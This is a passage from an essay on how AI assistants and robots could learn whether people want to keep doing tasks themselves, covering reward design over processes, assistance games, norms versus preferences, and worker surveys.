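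Automation may reach some pleasant work early. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 workers rate 171 tasks. Workers associated more happiness, creativity and freedom with the tasks that AI was most likely to be able to do or speed up, according to an index based on patents. Employers won't necessarily automate those tasks, but technical limits would do little to stop them.

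Wanting to be rid of a task is also different from wanting a machine to do it. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) asked workers whether anything important would change if they stopped doing a task. If nothing would, it is more useful for a manager to cancel the task than for an assistant to do it faster.

### What enjoyment is worth

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, measured how much accuracy people would give up for someone else's enjoyment. They asked 200 people to act as managers and assign projects to either a human worker or an AI. The managers knew how accurate each would be, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with her other work. The researchers modelled the chance of choosing the human as rising with

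b₁ × (human accuracy − AI accuracy) + b₂ × enjoyment.

The ratio b₁ ÷ b₂, the number of points of enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy, was about 3.5. It therefore took about 35 points of enjoyment to offset a 10-point accuracy advantage for the AI. Managers gave more weight to sparing the worker a task she would dislike than to giving her one she would like. In a second experiment, with 600 other people, the ratio was 3.0 for low-stakes projects and 6.1 for high-stakes ones.

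The researchers gave the same choices to 21 language models. Seventeen gave enjoyment more weight than people did when the stakes were low, but when the stakes were high, 19 gave it less, and five never chose a less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment. The decision can therefore depend heavily on which model makes it and how someone describes the stakes, even when the model is told exactly how much the worker enjoys the job, which an assistant at home would have to work out for itself.

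### When only the result counts

Each activity in *BEHAVIOR-1K* has a list of conditions that must hold at the end. In one example, the light is on, the tablecloth is on the table, and a clean wineglass and a plate with a cooked pie are on the cloth. These conditions are a good test of whether a robot can produce dinner, but they can be met no matter who bakes the pie.

Nora might cook for pleasure or out of habit. Suppose she enjoys it. Dinner is worth 10 to her, the effort of cooking takes away 2, and the pleasure of cooking adds 5. An evening when she cooks is then worth 13, and an evening when a robot cooks is worth 10. A reward function that scores only the dinner gives both evenings 10. If the designer also subtracts 2 for how tired Nora is at the end, the evening when she cooks scores 8, so the robot takes over the cooking, which looks kind but leaves her worse off.

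The repair is to score what happens along the way as well. Instead of a reward R(s) that depends only on the state of the kitchen, the designer can use

R(s, a, b),

where a is what Nora does at each moment and b is what the robot does. Stirring a sauce can then earn points when Nora does it and none when the robot does.

This still misses some preferences. Nora may want to tell her guests truthfully that she made the whole meal. When she serves it, neither the food nor anyone's current action shows who made the sauce an hour earlier. The designer has to either record that in the state or score the whole evening as one sequence of events. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about keeping a promise, which depends on what someone said earlier.

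Scoring sequences can also account for preferences unrelated to chores. Ruth might be content to shut her bedroom window on a stormy night but resent a controller that shut it for her. Someone may treasure a letter because they believe a friend wrote it, and feel cheated to learn that a machine did. People care whether their lives are getting better or worse, as well as how good they are now.

### The price of a richer reward

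Suppose dinner has six steps, and either Nora or the robot can do each one. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide the work, and all of them may produce the same meal. A learner that scores only the meal needs one number, but a learner that allows Nora to feel differently about every division needs 64. If it tried a new division every evening, it would take about nine weeks to try them all. If the order of the steps could vary freely and mattered to her too, there would be 46,080 possibilities.

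Nora's past behaviour covers only one of the 64 ways to divide the work, because she did all six steps herself before the robot arrived. An assistant may learn from years of her dinners how she likes her onions, but it will learn little about whether she would let the robot chop them. It can learn a process preference from behaviour only if the person had another way to get the same result and turned it down.

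A designer can simplify the problem by assuming that each step has its own value to Nora, regardless of who does the others. The learner then needs only six numbers, one per step, and the robot can offer to do one step at a time and record which offers she refuses. But this assumption may be wrong. Suppose chopping, frying and seasoning each take her 1 unit of effort, and she gets 5 units of pleasure only if she does all three. She will refuse every offer, since accepting one would save her 1 unit and lose her 5. The learner will then wrongly infer that she values each step for itself. If she comes home late one evening and the robot has already chopped and fried, it will leave the seasoning to her, even though she can no longer get the pleasure of doing all three and would rather sit down.

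Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if a designer scores whole sequences of events, a learner can again explain anything a person does by supposing that she values doing exactly that. They suggest more compact ways to describe preferences over time, such as logical rules about the order in which things should happen. These leave fewer possibilities, but someone still has to choose rules that suit the person.

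### Watching someone make coffee

Meaning Labs uses the example of a man making coffee to criticise the whole approach of learning from behaviour. He smells the beans, packs the grounds carefully into a moka pot and whistles while he adjusts the flame. Most people watching would guess that he enjoys making coffee. Meaning Labs claims that an assistant trained by cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original form of assistance game, is not "predisposed" to reach that conclusion, because the method gives such behaviour no special status.

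In principle, the assistant in an assistance game can conclude that a person likes doing a task himself. In the standard version, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published in 2016, the reward can depend on both players' actions as well as on the state. The assistant can therefore consider the reward function "he likes packing the pot himself."

Suppose an AI assistant starts with a one in ten chance that a man enjoys making his coffee. A man who enjoys it lingers over the beans on 70 per cent of mornings, and a man who only wants coffee does so on 10 per cent. After one morning of lingering, the probability that he enjoys it rises to 44 per cent, and after two to 84 per cent, if the mornings are independent. The assistant could also offer to make the coffee and see what he says. If he enjoys making it, the assistant may do best to let him.

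But if the designer included only rewards for having coffee, the probability starts at zero and stays there. The assistant will treat the sniffing as random error, much as the driving model treated Joan's fondness for the road past her sister's house as chance. The 10 per cent figure is also an assumption about people. If coffee drinkers often sniff beans to check that they are fresh, lingering is much weaker evidence of pleasure.

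The critics have a point in practice, because the robots that learned from an unbroken vase or a tidy shelf scored how things ended up, and their models had no term for who had done the tidying. The models that learned route preferences came closer, since all of Joan's routes end at her house and her preference among them is about the journey. But every trip in Google's data had a human driver, so the model can't be used to infer whether Joan would rather drive along the river herself or look out of the window while the car drives.

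Meaning Labs thinks stated goals are even worse, because a goal given to a machine is always a step towards something the person wants to do. In the notes, the writer says the coffee is a small and probably unnecessary step towards finishing an online post and enjoying the camaraderie that follows. This is a good reason not to make coffee as fast as possible, but his whistling suggests he may also enjoy making it. If he does, the assistant should leave the pot alone, and if he only wants to finish the post, it could bring him a cup. The assistant can't tell which is true this morning just from knowing that values matter more than goals.

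### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. A preference, in the technical sense, is only a ranking of one option above another, and leaves out the person's reasons for it. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as beauty, humour or health, so a system that has only the ranking will often predict badly how they will rank new options. Nora, who prefers cooking to ready meals, may love a robot that helps her cook for twelve if she values looking after people, but hate it if she values an hour of solitude in the kitchen.

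They also argue that some values can't be reduced to a common scale. Suppose Nora could join a choir on the evenings when she cooks for her elderly neighbour, and neither option seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly shorter bus ride to choir practice should make choir the better choice. If it doesn't, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, in which neither option is better but they aren't equal. Giving each option a single number can't represent that. They accept that people weigh their values against each other in narrow matters such as groceries or travel plans, and that learning a reward function can work well there.

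The researchers propose that a general assistant should instead aim to meet the standards that suit its role. A good assistant admits that it is uncertain what someone wants, and is wary of assuming that a preference in one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know the answer. It lets the person's values change without manipulating them, and it respects other people. The researchers think companies already do something like this when they train language models on human ratings, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

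This proposal suits process preferences well. An assistant that follows such standards would not take over Nora's kitchen based on a guess, even a fairly confident one. It could also act sensibly if she had no settled preference about the chopping, whereas a system that only satisfies preferences would have none to satisfy.

The best reply is that a preference can have rich content even though a ranking is simple. Nora can rank whole evenings, including who cooked, why, and whether anyone pressed her to accept help. She can also rank them as she would if she were well informed, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept as a partial solution. This answers much of the complaint about missing content, but it requires far more evidence and doesn't remove the gaps.

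Norms also leave many details open. A robot can't work out from "Respect her autonomy" whether Nora wants the onions chopped, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. A role can also have bad norms. The humanoids' Prime Directive was a standard for servants, and it didn't help Underhill. The researchers would answer that everyone affected should agree on the standards and that good ones protect autonomy. But then the rule protecting Underhill is that his own wishes count, which makes his preferences central again. Their argument is stronger against maximising an estimated reward than against treating preferences as the main evidence of how someone wants to live.

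### Machines nobody has lived with

Asking people what they want to keep doing avoids many of these problems, but they may not have formed those preferences yet. Few of the people who rated robots for *BEHAVIOR-1K* are likely to have lived with one that cleaned the bath. Wheeler and colleagues told respondents who had never done a task to answer hypothetically. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) notes that studies of workers' preferences mainly examine what workers want AI to do, rather than what happens once it is in use and someone is responsible for its work.

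People can misjudge both which tasks they want to keep and which they want to give up. A man who says he would never let a machine mow his lawn may be delighted to have his Saturdays free. A woman who gladly hands over the cooking may find after a few months that the evenings feel long and her neighbour no longer drops in. Workers may also shade their answers because they fear for their jobs, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use of the chatbot Claude in the winter of 2024–25. People who say in a survey that they want automation may not go on to use it, though the low share may also reflect who had access to the chatbot and what it could do.

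A trial, like Frank's two weeks of free heating, would be more informative. Nora could have a kitchen robot for two months, with an easy way to take back any step of the cooking. The steps she took back would be good evidence of what she wants to do herself, because she would have had a real alternative for the first time. The steps she left to the robot would be weaker evidence of what she is happy to give up, since she might just have got out of the habit of cooking.
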